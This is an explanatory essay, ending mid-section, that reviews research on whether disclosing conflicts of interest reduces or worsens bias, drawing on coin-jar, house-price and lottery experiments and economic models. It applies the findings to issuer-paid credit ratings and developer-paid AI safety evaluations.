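# Does Disclosing a Conflict of Interest Reduce Bias in Paid Assessments or License It?

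## What is a conflict of interest in a paid assessment, and what is disclosure meant to do?

A conflict of interest exists when someone who gives a professional judgement gains if that judgement leans one way, whatever the truth is. Paid assessments create such conflicts because the party that most wants a favourable verdict often pays for it. Companies pay the accountants who audit their books, and borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. The usual remedy is disclosure, which means telling the people who rely on the judgement that the conflict exists. Experiments since 2005 have found that disclosure can leave those people worse off, while others have found that it helps. The disagreement now matters for a new kind of assessment, in which outside organisations test advanced AI systems, sometimes for a fee from the companies that build them.

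### Advisers, audiences and conflicts

An adviser is anyone who gives an informed judgement that others rely on, such as a doctor, stock analyst, auditor or rating agency. The audience is the people who use that judgement to form an estimate or make a decision. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) describe the conflict as one between the adviser's professional responsibilities and personal interests, which are often about money but can also concern power or status.

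A conflict of interest lies in the adviser's incentives, while bias is how far the judgement itself leans from the truth towards the interest of whoever pays. An adviser can have a conflict without being biased, and a heavily biased adviser may be sincere. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain point out in *The Burden of Disclosure* that advisers who want to be fair often do not know that their judgement has shifted, or by how much. An audience looking for dishonest advisers will therefore miss many cases of bias.

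Credit ratings are a familiar example of a conflict of interest. A company that wants to sell bonds, the issuer, pays an agency to grade how likely it is to repay them, and investors rely on the grade. This issuer-pays arrangement gives the agency a reason to grade generously, since the issuer can take its next bond to another agency. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats payment by issuers as a conflict of interest under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). It permits the conflict if the agency discloses it in its registration form and enforces written policies for managing it. However, an agency may not rate a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year, even if it discloses the conflict. The SEC still enforces that limit. In March 2026 it refused the rating firm Egan-Jones a temporary exemption after a client had asked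 the firm for an unusually large number of ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

Suppose a developer, meaning a company that builds advanced AI models, wants to release a new model and pays an outside organisation, an AI evaluator, to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator has to make many small decisions, such as how many attempts to give the model, how skilfully to prompt it, and whether to call a middling result "limited" or "concerning". Each decision can favour the developer without anyone lying. The audience for the results includes governments, businesses that might buy the model, and members of the public who will never see the test. Real AI evaluators differ in how much they depend on developers' money, but wherever the developer pays, the structure is the same as in credit rating.

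In both cases, the work is also hard for outsiders to check, which explains why anyone would disclose the payment instead. In *Disclosure*, a review of the economics and psychology of disclosure, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) distinguish information that outsiders can verify from information that they cannot. A laboratory can check a restaurant's calorie counts, but nobody can check whether a doctor who recommends a clinical trial believes that it suits the patient or is thinking of the referral fee. When a judgement is hard to check, a regulator can still make the adviser reveal the incentive behind it. A safety test is more like the doctor's opinion than the calorie count, because few readers have the access or skill to run it again.

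Disclosure can be mandatory, as when the SEC requires it of rating agencies, or voluntary, as when an AI evaluator chooses to state in its report that the developer paid for the work. In theory the difference should hardly matter, provided the audience notices when a disclosure is missing. Advisers without a conflict have every reason to say so, so a sceptical audience will assume the worst of anyone who stays silent, and conflicted advisers gain nothing by silence. Loewenstein and his co-authors doubt that people notice, citing research on films that studios release without showing them to critics first. Filmgoers ought to take the absence of reviews as a bad sign, yet these films initially do better than films that critics saw early and panned.

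### Why regulators favour disclosure

In *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sah and Cain say that disclosure appeals to people across the political spectrum because it acknowledges the problem while requiring minimal regulation. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, does not require a company to have a financial expert on its board. A company without one only has to disclose that and explain why.

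Disclosure also leaves the business model unchanged, whereas ending issuer-pays would require someone else to fund credit ratings. After the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC tightened its supervision of the rating agencies without abolishing issuer-pays. According to the SEC (2025), some of its newer rules address the agencies' governance and conflicts directly, while others aim to increase disclosure and narrow the information gap between agencies and the users of ratings.

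Disclosure also respects people's choices. Diners can use or ignore the calorie count on a menu, whereas a ban on rich food would bind them all. President Obama's Executive Order 13563 directed federal agencies to consider approaches that keep "flexibility and freedom of choice for the public", including disclosure requirements. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office during Obama's first term, builds on the order in an essay that describes such tools as effective and low in cost.

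*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on disclosure, suggests a less flattering explanation: the regulated may like disclosure because it spares them something worse. When regulators wanted to stop accounting firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, the firms insisted that disclosure would be adequate, and Congress barred the practice only after a long fight. Tobacco companies had not wanted warning labels, but later cited them in court as proof that smokers knew the risks. Regulators also benefit, because disclosure makes the audience partly responsible for protecting itself. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject disclosure altogether. "What fails should be abandoned," they write, as quoted in the book review *TMI?*. The review also raises the concern that enthusiasm for cheap and gentle tools has made rules that limit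 choice look illegitimate.

None of this settles whether disclosure works. A remedy can suit an industry very well and still protect the people who rely on it.

### The economic argument

The standard case for disclosure is that people who know about a bias can correct for it. Suppose investors know that agencies grade bonds ten points too high on a hundred-point scale whenever the issuer pays. They can subtract ten points from each such grade and get the right figure, so the conflict does them no harm. This requires knowing both the direction and the size of the bias. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah add that advisers who want the audience to value their advice will foresee this correction, and will either avoid conflicts or offer credible assurance that someone is managing them.

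Much of this reasoning goes back to a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which an informed party sends a message to a less informed one and both know how far their interests diverge. The further their interests diverge, the less useful the message is to the receiver and the worse both parties do. So even in this idealised case, knowing about a conflict is worse than not having one. Cain also notes a gap in the model as evidence for disclosure. Crawford and Sobel did not analyse an audience that is unaware of the adviser's incentives, and judging a disclosure rule requires comparing that audience with one that knows them.

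Cain sets three conditions for disclosure to work. The audience must be able to estimate whether, and how much, the conflict has swayed the adviser. The audience must also be able to correct for that influence. Finally, the disclosure itself must not cause harm that the audience fails to correct.

To estimate how much a conflict influences an assessment, the audience would have to know how tempting this adviser finds the money, how seriously this adviser takes professional norms, and how incentives affect judgement in general. Typical disclosures provide little of this information. The SEC's rule calls for the type of conflict, so an investor learns that issuers pay the rating agency and can infer the likely direction of the bias, but not its size. Investors can at least compare past ratings with later bond defaults. A reader who learns that a developer paid for a safety test has, so far,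 much less of a record for judging how much to discount the result.

### Bias minus discount

The discount is how far the audience corrects the advice to allow for the adviser's interest. Since the advice equals the truth plus the bias, and the audience's estimate equals the advice minus the discount, the truth drops out and leaves a simple sum:

remaining error = adviser's bias − audience's discount

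Disclosure can change both the assessor's bias and the audience's discount for it. If the audience was discounting too little to begin with, disclosure protects it only when the discount grows by more than the bias does. Cain describes nearly the same test, a balance between the discounting disclosure prompts and the distortion it induces.

In this invented example, a bond deserves a score of 60 out of 100. The issuer pays the agency that rates the bond and benefits from a higher score.

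| | Agency's score | Bias | Investors' discount | Investors' estimate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 70 | 10 | 2 | 68 | 8 |
| Disclosure helps | 72 | 12 | 9 | 63 | 3 |
| Disclosure hurts | 80 | 20 | 7 | 73 | 13 |

In the middle row, the agency inflates its score by two more points after disclosure, but investors discount the score by seven more points, so their error falls from 8 to 3. In the bottom row, investors more than triple their discount, but the agency adds ten points of bias, so they end up further from the truth than they would have been without disclosure. An experimenter who measured only investors' scepticism would have counted disclosure as a success in both rows.

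Disclosure cannot make advice more biased when a fixed formula produces the score or when the advice is already as slanted as it can get. In those cases, as Cain observes, a warning is likely to do at least some good. An audience can also discount advice too much. If the agency had given an honest 60 despite its conflict, investors who subtracted nine points would have arrived at 51, and disclosure would have led them away from an accurate score.

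A disclosure rule that reduces the average error may still make many people's estimates worse, because people's discounts vary widely, as Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report. Suppose that in the middle row half of the investors ignore the disclosure and half take off 18 points. The average discount is still nine and the average error still three. But the trusting half now overestimate the bond by 12 points and the suspicious half underestimate it by six, so investors miss by an average of nine points in one direction or the other, slightly more than the eight they all missed by without disclosure.

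### What disclosure might change

Disclosure might change what the adviser says. An adviser might slant a judgement less for fear that a forewarned audience will dismiss it, or slant it more to make up for the audience's discounting. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005) found in the laboratory that advisers slanted their judgements more, but Cain and Banker (*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, 2020) acknowledge that experimental results are mixed on whether disclosure works.

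Disclosure might also change what the audience makes of the advice, which is the effect most people have in mind when they call for transparency. For this to help, the audience must be free to act on its doubts as well as discount the advice more heavily. The SEC's staff describe guidelines at many pension plans and mutual funds that require ratings from particular agencies. A fund manager bound by such guidelines can fully understand that issuers pay for the ratings and still have to follow them when buying.

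Disclosure might also change whether the adviser accepts the conflict at all. A doctor who would have to tell patients about a drug company's gifts may decide to stop taking them. Loewenstein and colleagues, writing about medicine in 2012, judged that when disclosure works, it typically does so by influencing the people it is about more than the people who receive it. Carmakers quickly changed their designs after the publication of statistics on how often cars roll over, and food-borne illness fell in Los Angeles after the city began to publicly grade restaurants' hygiene. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein observed that nearly all earlier experiments on conflicts of interest had given advisers a conflict they could not refuse. Such experiments can measure advisers' bias and how much recipients discount the advice, but not whether advisers would have refused the conflict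 if they could.

This omission can reverse the conclusion about whether disclosure reduces error. In the bottom row of the table, disclosure raised the error from 8 to 13. But if some agencies give up issuers' fees rather than declare them, score bonds accurately, and have their scores trusted by investors, their error is zero. Disclosure then reduces the average error if more than 5 in 13 agencies (about 38%) give up the fees, even though the rest still have an error of 13.

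How many assessors would give up conflicted income depends on who else will pay them. A doctor loses little by refusing a free lunch. A rating agency that gives up issuers' fees needs other income, and the obvious alternative, subscriptions from investors, is also on the SEC's list of conflicts, because subscribers may own bonds whose prices a rating would move. An AI evaluator that turns down a developer's money needs a government, a foundation or some other customer to pay for the test.

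## Do advisers give more biased advice once their conflict is disclosed?

In experiments where advisers cannot refuse a conflict, disclosing it has often led them to give more biased advice. The best-known evidence comes from students valuing jars of coins, and a later version with house prices has been replicated. Other experiments found no increase in bias, and psychologists have grown doubtful about one of the two mechanisms proposed to explain such increases.

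### The coin jars

In 2005, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore reported an experiment with 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, which Cain describes in full in his dissertation. The researchers randomly assigned each student to be an adviser or an estimator, the audience for the advice. Over six rounds, the estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins. The jars held $10.01 to $27.06, with an average of $18.16.

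The advisers had better information than the estimators. They could examine each jar closely, and they knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and they knew that advisers had been given a range but not what it was. Before the estimators saw the jar, each adviser wrote a suggested value on a form, and an experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each estimator. Students knew one another only by code, and an estimator could get a different adviser in every round, so advisers had no reputation to protect.

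Estimators earned $5.00 for coming within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. Advisers without a conflict were paid the same amount as their estimator, and a note on the form told the estimator so. Advisers with a conflict earned money only if the estimator guessed too high, from $1.00 for an overestimate of 50 cents to a dollar, up to $5.50 for one of more than $5. For half of the conflicted advisers, the estimator did not know this. For the other half, a note in large bold type under the advice told the estimator that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was.

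All advisers also recorded their own best estimate of each jar's value, earning up to $2.00 if it was accurate, so a reader can compare what they believed with the advice they gave. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid everyone what they had earned in it, plus $7.50 for taking part.

| Average per round | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
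| Adviser's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between advice and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

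Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which conflicted advisers inflated their advice, from $3.32 to $7.10 above what they believed. The difference is statistically significant and fairly large, at about 0.7 standard deviations, but it comes from only 43 advisers. The advisers' own estimates of the jars' value hardly changed, which means they knew they were inflating their advice. The researchers excluded two suggestions from one adviser in the disclosed group, of $0.01 and $4,000.

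The evidence that disclosure hurt estimators is less clear. They discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their errors grew by about $1.55, which was significant, and their earnings fell by 34 cents, which narrowly missed significance. With disclosure, advisers overshot by $6.00 and estimators took off $6.02, so the average estimate of $18.14 almost matched the true average of $18.16. Estimators earned less because their individual guesses missed by more, some too high and some too low.

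The near-perfect average is partly an accident. People tend to underestimate jars of coins, and even advisers without a conflict thought the jars held about $2.50 less than they did, so inflated advice pushed estimators towards the truth. Cain therefore repeated the analysis using the unconflicted advisers' own estimates in place of the real values. On that measure, disclosure raised estimators' average error from $4.52 to $6.20 and cut what they would have earned from $1.89 to $1.42, both significant differences. The adjustment is reasonable, but it compares estimators' answers with honest opinions, not with the actual contents of the jars. The finding about advisers does not depend on this adjustment.

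### Two explanations

The researchers proposed two reasons why disclosure might make advice worse. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice to make up for the discount they expect. Suppose an estimator would guess $16 without help, and then moves some fraction *w* of the way from $16 to the advice:

estimate = 16 + *w* × (advice − 16)

An adviser who wants the estimate to reach $22 has to suggest $24 if *w* is three-quarters, but $28 if disclosure makes the estimator warier and *w* falls to a half. The adviser can therefore suggest a higher number after disclosure without being any greedier.

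In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein and colleagues concede that it may not make much logical sense for advisers to inflate their advice more after disclosure. If more inflation pays better, an adviser without scruples should already be inflating as much as possible before any disclosure. The objection only partly applies to the coin experiment, because an adviser's pay stopped rising once the estimate was $5 above the true value. An adviser who thought a jar held $17 therefore had reason to push the estimate up to about $22, but no higher.

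The other explanation is moral licensing. It assumes that most advisers want to treat people fairly, that this wish limits their bias, and that disclosure weakens the restraint. The term covers two different ideas, which do not always lead to the same predictions.

One explanation is that advisers who have disclosed a conflict might feel entitled to some self-interest because they have been honest about it. Loewenstein and colleagues point to a 2001 study by the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, who found that people who had been able to show that they were not prejudiced were then more likely to act on a prejudice. Another explanation is that misleading an audience seems fairer once they know to expect bias. Cain and Banker describe advisers who feel less obliged to help people who, having been warned, can look after themselves.

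The credit version fits the coin experiment poorly because the advisers did not disclose anything themselves. The note was already printed on the form. In the later experiment with house prices, advisers copied out a disclosure by hand, but it began by stating that they were required to make it. It is hard to see why anyone would feel virtuous about a disclosure they were forced to make. The fair-warning version avoids this problem because it requires only that advisers know the audience knows about the conflict.

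### Telling the explanations apart

The three ideas make different predictions when the audience cannot discount the advice or never learns of the conflict. The table below shows each prediction, compared with no disclosure.

| What the adviser believes | Strategic exaggeration | Credit for honesty | Fair warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audience sees the disclosure and can discount | More bias | More bias | More bias |
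| The audience sees it but has to follow the advice anyway | No change | More bias | Little or no change |
| The adviser discloses, but the audience never reads it | No change | More bias | No change |
| Someone else tells the audience, and the adviser discloses nothing | More bias | No change | More bias |

The second row resembles the fund manager whose guidelines require ratings from particular agencies. An agency has no need to exaggerate more when the manager must follow its ratings, and a warning is of little use to a manager who cannot act on it. The third row resembles a conflict statement in an appendix that nobody opens. If advisers feel that disclosing a conflict entitles them to give biased advice, this is the worst kind of disclosure, because it frees the adviser without helping the audience correct for the bias. If either of the other explanations is right, an unread disclosure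 does neither good nor harm.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested the two mechanisms in separate studies. Study 1 tested strategy. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, as strategic exaggeration predicts. A smaller group made theirs less biased because they expected a forewarned audience to dismiss anything too obviously inflated. Whether strategy alone raises average bias after disclosure therefore depends on how many advisers think in each way, and that balance could easily change with the setting.

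Cain and Banker describe Study 2, in which advisers rated how ethical it was to give advice outside a range that contained the true number of jelly beans in a jar. They judged it less unethical to mislead someone on purpose if a disclosure had come first. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strong evidence of moral licensing. It is good evidence that disclosure makes deception seem more acceptable, which the fair-warning version requires. But the study measured what people think is permissible, not what they then do, and someone can regard a small deception as excusable without committing it.

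Together, the two studies make both mechanisms plausible, but they do not show how much each contributed to the extra $3.78 of inflation in the coin experiment.

### House prices and a replication

The main experiment in the 2011 paper replaced the coins with houses, which people know how to value. Cain reports that 261 people took part and that estimators guessed the selling prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers had extra information, including recent prices of similar houses nearby. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, so an adviser who gave absurd advice early risked losing the estimator's trust.

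Advisers again inflated their advice by more when the estimator knew of the conflict. Their suggestions exceeded their own estimates by $31,351 when the conflict was hidden and by $51,562 when it was disclosed. Their own estimates were again nearly identical in the two groups, at between $203,000 and $204,000. The increase is about 0.45 standard deviations, smaller than in the coin experiment but still substantial.

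In a University of Chicago announcement of the paper, *A study of house prices* (2010), its authors wrote that the benefits of disclosure may outweigh its risks as long as people can interpret it and nobody treats it as a substitute for eliminating the conflict.

In 2019 the behavioural scientist Sunita Sah published a direct replication of the house-price experiment, with only slight changes on the audience's side. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. As in the original, Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on the level, accuracy or scepticism of the audience's estimates, though the audience earned less with disclosure when Sah pooled the two experiments. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, classes the result as successful and lists no other replication of the paper. Sah had written several papers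 with Cain and Loewenstein, so a replication by researchers unconnected to the original team would be stronger evidence.

Another experiment by Sah had a similar result. In *The Virtuous Investor*, a blog post about moral licensing in finance, Joachim Klement describes how 588 volunteers gave investment advice to three imaginary clients. They could recommend Fund A, which paid them no commission, or Fund B, which did. Without disclosure, advisers slightly favoured Fund A on average, although a substantial minority recommended Fund B. Having to disclose the commission shifted their advice towards Fund B. No real client could discount the advice, so licensing is a more natural explanation than strategic exaggeration, although volunteers could still have pictured a wary client. The volunteers were not professional advisers. Reminding them to put clients first reduced their bias.

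### Experiments that found no increase

*Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) most directly challenges the claim that disclosure makes advice more biased. In its experiment, deceptive advice and mistrust were as common with disclosure as without it. The experiment was designed to separate advisers' strategic reactions to disclosure from their moral ones, and the researchers also measured how advisers expected decision-makers to respond. Advisers did not expect a drastic response, so they had little reason to exaggerate. They also did not regard deception as more acceptable after disclosure.

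The experiment undermines the assumption that disclosure reliably produces these motives. It also conflicts directly with Study 2 of the 2011 paper, in which people found deception more acceptable after a disclosure. But the fact that bias did not rise does not refute the two mechanisms, because neither motive could have raised it if neither was present.

An experiment on financial advice, published in 2017, also found neither licensing nor strategic exaggeration. The conflict harmed clients, as expected, but disclosing it harmed the adviser and left clients no worse off. The experiment had only 26 advisers in the group without disclosure and 28 in the group with it. By a standard power calculation, an experiment of that size would detect an effect as large as the one in the house-price study less than half the time, so its failure to find an increase in bias is weak evidence that there was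 none.

### Why the results differ

How easily advisers can deny bias may explain part of the difference in results. A house has no obvious correct price, and an adviser can suggest $24 in apparent good faith for a jar that could hold anything from $10 to $30. Cain and Banker argue that this "plausible deniability" distinguishes the experiments in which disclosure backfires from those in which it helps. In several of the experiments where disclosure helped, advisers knew the true value within a narrow range and gave advice outside it, so feedback exposed them as liars. Disclosure is much more damaging when the audience can already see that the adviser has lied. In most professional work the audience cannot see this, so Cain and Banker regard the coin and house experiments as more realistic.

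Cain is defending his own experiments here, and his argument needs a test that varies how much advisers know while holding everything else constant. It also fits poorly with his point that conflicts in professions like medicine mostly cause unintentional bias. In both the coin and the house experiments, advisers wrote down numbers well above what they privately believed. Disclosure made them deceive people more, but that is weak evidence of how it would affect a doctor who sincerely overrates a drug, since a doctor unaware of the bias cannot be deliberately exaggerating. Such a doctor could still become less careful after disclosing, for instance by looking less hard for evidence against the drug, but these experiments did not measure that.

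The form of the advice may matter too. In the coin and house experiments, advisers chose a number and could always make it higher. Ismayilov and Potters counted how often advisers deceived people, which would miss an adviser who was already misleading and became more so. Strategic exaggeration in particular requires a scale, such as the one a credit rating agency uses. An auditor who can only approve or refuse to approve a set of accounts has much less room to exaggerate.

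The advisers in the 2017 experiment also encountered wording from Australian law on an adviser's duty to clients. Such a reminder might counteract any licence that disclosure gives, as the client-first reminder seems to have done in Sah's fund experiment. If so, the experiments' results may conflict only for advisers who have a duty in mind, not for students given no such reminder.

Results from individual students may not apply to organisations, which produce most paid assessments. Cain thinks groups would do no better than individuals, and perhaps worse. He cites experiments in which groups cooperated with other groups much less than individuals did with other individuals, and made stingier offers than individuals when dividing money. People favour members of their own group, so a team of advisers may look after one another at the expense of the audience. Cain considers this evidence plausible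 but not indisputable. None of it involves disclosure, or the reviewers and compliance staff who might catch an inflated judgement before it is issued.

### How well moral licensing has held up

Researchers have also tested moral licensing outside disclosure, in studies of hiring, charity, shopping and the environment. The effect once seemed well established, and a 2015 meta-analysis of published experiments put its average size at 0.31 standard deviations. That estimate may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results.

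Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, tried to avoid that problem by repeating experiments chosen at random from the literature. They narrowed 224 articles to about 110 suitable studies, from 53 papers, that could run online. Each of 22 doctoral students then repeated one study with two and a half times as many participants as the original, and published the analysis plan in advance. Don Moore, a co-author of the coin experiment, helped teach their seminar.

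| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Moral consistency (good behaviour leads to more good behaviour) | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% is two of the 25 findings covered by the replications, and one of those two was only marginally significant. In 80% of cases, the effect was smaller than in the original study. Most of the original studies were also too small. Donnelly and colleagues calculate that the typical one had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size found in the replication. They suggest that the effect may be real but smaller than researchers thought, or that many of the original findings may have been false positives.

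This conclusion may not fully apply to disclosure. None of the manipulations that Donnelly and colleagues list involves a conflict of interest, and the online replications could not include experiments that needed people in a room together. The two replications that showed some licensing, on underreporting income and on other immoral acts, are closer to biased advice than the studies of charity and the environment, where good behaviour tended to lead to more of it. However, two findings out of 25 are too few to establish a pattern.

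Licensing may also depend on whether anyone is watching. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a preregistered meta-analysis, tests the idea that people behave worse after a good deed not only because they feel better about themselves but also because others have seen it. An adviser who discloses a conflict has a witness if someone reads the disclosure. An observation effect would fit the credit version of licensing better than the audit's results do, but it would also mean that an unread disclosure does not license biased advice.

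The doubts about moral licensing weaken one explanation of the coin and house results, but not the results themselves. Advisers could have inflated their advice because they expected their audience to discount it, or because misleading a warned audience seemed acceptable. Neither reason depends on the moral licensing that the replications failed to find. The consistency results also raise the possibility that disclosure could make some advisers more careful, if people often follow one honest act with another. Some of the experiments on professional norms suggest that disclosure can have this effect.

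### Disclosure can hurt even rational people

These explanations all involve people who behave imperfectly. In 2008 the economists Ming Li and Kristóf Madarász used a model to show that mandatory disclosure can also do harm when the adviser and the audience are both fully rational. Loewenstein and colleagues cited this model in their 2014 review of disclosure as evidence that people can lose good advice even if they do not overreact to learning of a conflict.

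Li and Madarász build on Crawford and Sobel's model to compare an audience that knows the adviser's bias with one that has to guess it. An invented example shows how not knowing the bias can help.

Suppose a house is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100. The adviser knows the value but can only call it "high" or "low". Half of advisers want the buyer to overestimate the value by 30 points, and the other half want the buyer to underestimate it by 30 points.

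If the buyer knows that the adviser wants a high estimate, the buyer learns nothing from the advice. The answer "low" would be informative only if the adviser were willing to give it for cheap houses. But an adviser who wants to add 30 points always prefers the higher of the two estimates that an informative answer would lead to, even for a house worth nothing. The buyer knows this, so they ignore the advice and guess 50. The same happens in reverse with an adviser who wants a low estimate.

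Now suppose the buyer does not know whether the adviser wants a high or a low estimate. An adviser who wants a high estimate calls any house worth more than 20 "high", while one who wants a low estimate does so only above 80. Four times out of five, a "high" report comes from the first kind of adviser, whose "high" houses are worth 60 on average. The rest come from the second kind, whose "high" houses average 90. The buyer's best estimate after hearing "high" is therefore 66, and by the same reasoning it is 34 after hearing "low". Given these estimates, neither kind of adviser gains by changing their answer.

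| | Buyer knows which way the adviser leans | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's estimate after "high" | 50 | 66 |
| Buyer's estimate after "low" | 50 | 34 |
| Buyer's typical error | 29 | 24 |
| Adviser's typical distance from the estimate they want | 42 | 30 |

The last two rows are root-mean-square figures, which give large errors extra weight. Both sides do better when the bias stays hidden. Neither kind of adviser is more honest, but a buyer who is unsure of the adviser's motive doesn't dismiss the answer, and so gets some rough information that disclosure would have eliminated.

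The example depends on the buyer not knowing which way the adviser leans. The case for hiding a conflict is therefore much weaker when the payer's wishes are obvious, as with issuer-pays ratings, than when they are not, as with a consultant who might be working for either the buyer or the seller.

In a preliminary paper, *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, Li and Liu (2022) examine advisers whose information the audience can verify. The audience may not know what the adviser's conflict is or whether the adviser has any useful information. They find that disclosing the bias does harm when the bias is not too large and the adviser is unlikely to be well informed. The harm is greater when the audience is more uncertain about the nature of the conflict. This is uncomfortable for regulators, who usually most want disclosure to help audiences that know little about an adviser's interests.

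## Do audiences discount advice enough when a conflict is disclosed?

Audiences seldom discount advice by the right amount, even when a disclosure makes them more suspicious. In experiments, people often discount biased advice too little, and some follow it more closely after learning of the conflict. Doctors and scientists have mostly ignored conflicts of interest in the research they read. In one study where doctors did react, they discounted both careful and careless trials. Large investors on the New York Stock Exchange discounted advice much more accurately, although the study that found this did not test disclosure.

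### Why the right discount is hard to find

A disclosure usually reveals the likely direction of an adviser's bias but not its size, so the audience has to guess how much to discount the advice. Sah and colleagues write that people tend to correct for bias too little and often erratically. One cause is anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen, even when that number is clearly biased. A sceptical investor who reads a score of 80 adjusts down from 80 and is likely to stop too soon. The coin-jar estimators discounted erratically, getting the amount about right on average but not individually.

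People also make exceptions for advisers they know. Sah and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which many patients accepted that conflicts might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine that their own doctor was affected.

An audience free of these habits would still struggle to discount advice correctly, because advisers with the same conflict respond to it differently. Suppose that every rating agency takes issuers' fees, but half score bonds honestly and half add 20 points. An investor who knows this, but not which agencies are honest, might take 10 points off every score. That discount is correct on average, but it leaves every honest score 10 points too low and every inflated score 10 points too high. An investor who ignored the conflict would be exactly right half the time and 20 points too high the other half, so the average error would also be 10 points. The uniform discount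 prevents the largest errors but does not reduce the average error. It also removes the honest agencies' reward, because investors discount their scores as much as everyone else's.

Audiences can discount too little, discount too much, or discount good and bad work equally. Researchers can tell whether a discount is the right size only if they know the true value, as they do for a jar of coins or a house that has sold. Most studies of doctors and scientists lack a true value, so they can show whether readers react to a disclosure but not whether they react enough.

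### Discounting too little

In the house-price experiment, Study 3 in the 2011 paper by Cain and colleagues, estimates could be compared with a true value. Advisers inflated their suggestions by about $20,000 more after disclosure, so estimators had to discount the advice by roughly that much more to be no worse off. They did not discount it enough, and the researchers conclude that disclosure backfires when this happens. The harm was modest, however, since neither this experiment nor Sah's replication found much effect on the accuracy of the estimates.

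The remedy identified in Study 4 was to show people biased and unbiased advice together and make the contrast explicit. This probably works because people can then see the size of the bias, which a disclosure leaves out. A buyer could compare a conflicted valuation of $260,000 with an independent one of $210,000. But someone has to provide the independent valuation, and a buyer who has one hardly needs the conflicted one. The idea is more practical when a few independent checks can serve many people. For example, if a regulator re-scored a sample of the bonds each agency had rated, investors could see how generous each agency tends to be.

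### Trusting advisers less and following them more

People may also follow advice they distrust. Sah and colleagues showed this in six experiments with 1,170 people, most of them members of the public recruited in Pittsburgh. Each chooser picked lottery A or lottery B, then rolled a die for a prize. Lottery A was plainly better. In a pilot for the first experiment, 98% of people preferred it, and on average they would have paid about $30 for its prizes and $11 for lottery B's.

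The adviser was a stranger who recommended lottery A or B on a form, handed it to the chooser and, in most versions, watched them decide. In most versions, an adviser with a conflict got a turn at the lottery only if the chooser picked B. Advisers who had to disclose wrote on the form that they would get a die-roll if the chooser picked B and nothing for A. In the first five experiments, choosers could see every prize, so they could tell which lottery was better without advice.

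When the adviser had no conflict, 93% of choosers picked A. The table shows how many picked B, the worse lottery, when the adviser had a conflict.

| Experiment | Pairs | Conflict hidden | Adviser discloses | Third party discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small prizes | 93 | 42% | 76% | |
| 2. Larger prizes | 62 | 30% | 75% | |
| 3. Source of the disclosure | 72 | | 75% | 53% |
| 4. Whether the adviser knows of the disclosure | 126 | | 77% | 60% if the adviser knows, 43% if not |
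| 5. Choice made in private | 71 | 12% | 42% | |
| 5. Choice made in front of the adviser, then a private chance to change it | 68 | 21% | 71%, falling to 41% | |
| 6. Adviser knows more than the chooser | 66 | 55% | 82% | |

In every comparison between a disclosed and a hidden conflict, disclosure led more people to choose the worse lottery. Raising the top prize to a $50 voucher in Experiment 2 widened the gap. The effect remained in Experiment 6, which was closer to real advice because only the adviser knew what one of the prizes was.

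The choosers were following advisers they did not trust. In Experiment 1, the researchers asked choosers whose adviser had recommended B whether the adviser had put the chooser's interests first. With disclosure, agreement fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale, and discomfort at turning down the recommendation rose from 2.57 to 3.14.

People can fully discount an adviser's biased advice and still follow it because they feel obliged to. Subtracting the discount from the bias does not capture this harm, because it measures only the effect on what people believe.

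### Why people follow advice they distrust

Sah and colleagues compare a disclosure to a beggar's appeal and call the resulting pressure to comply the panhandler effect. Regulators intend the words "I gain if you choose B" as a warning, but the person being advised may hear them as a request. Refusing a request to someone's face is unpleasant, especially when both people know it has been made.

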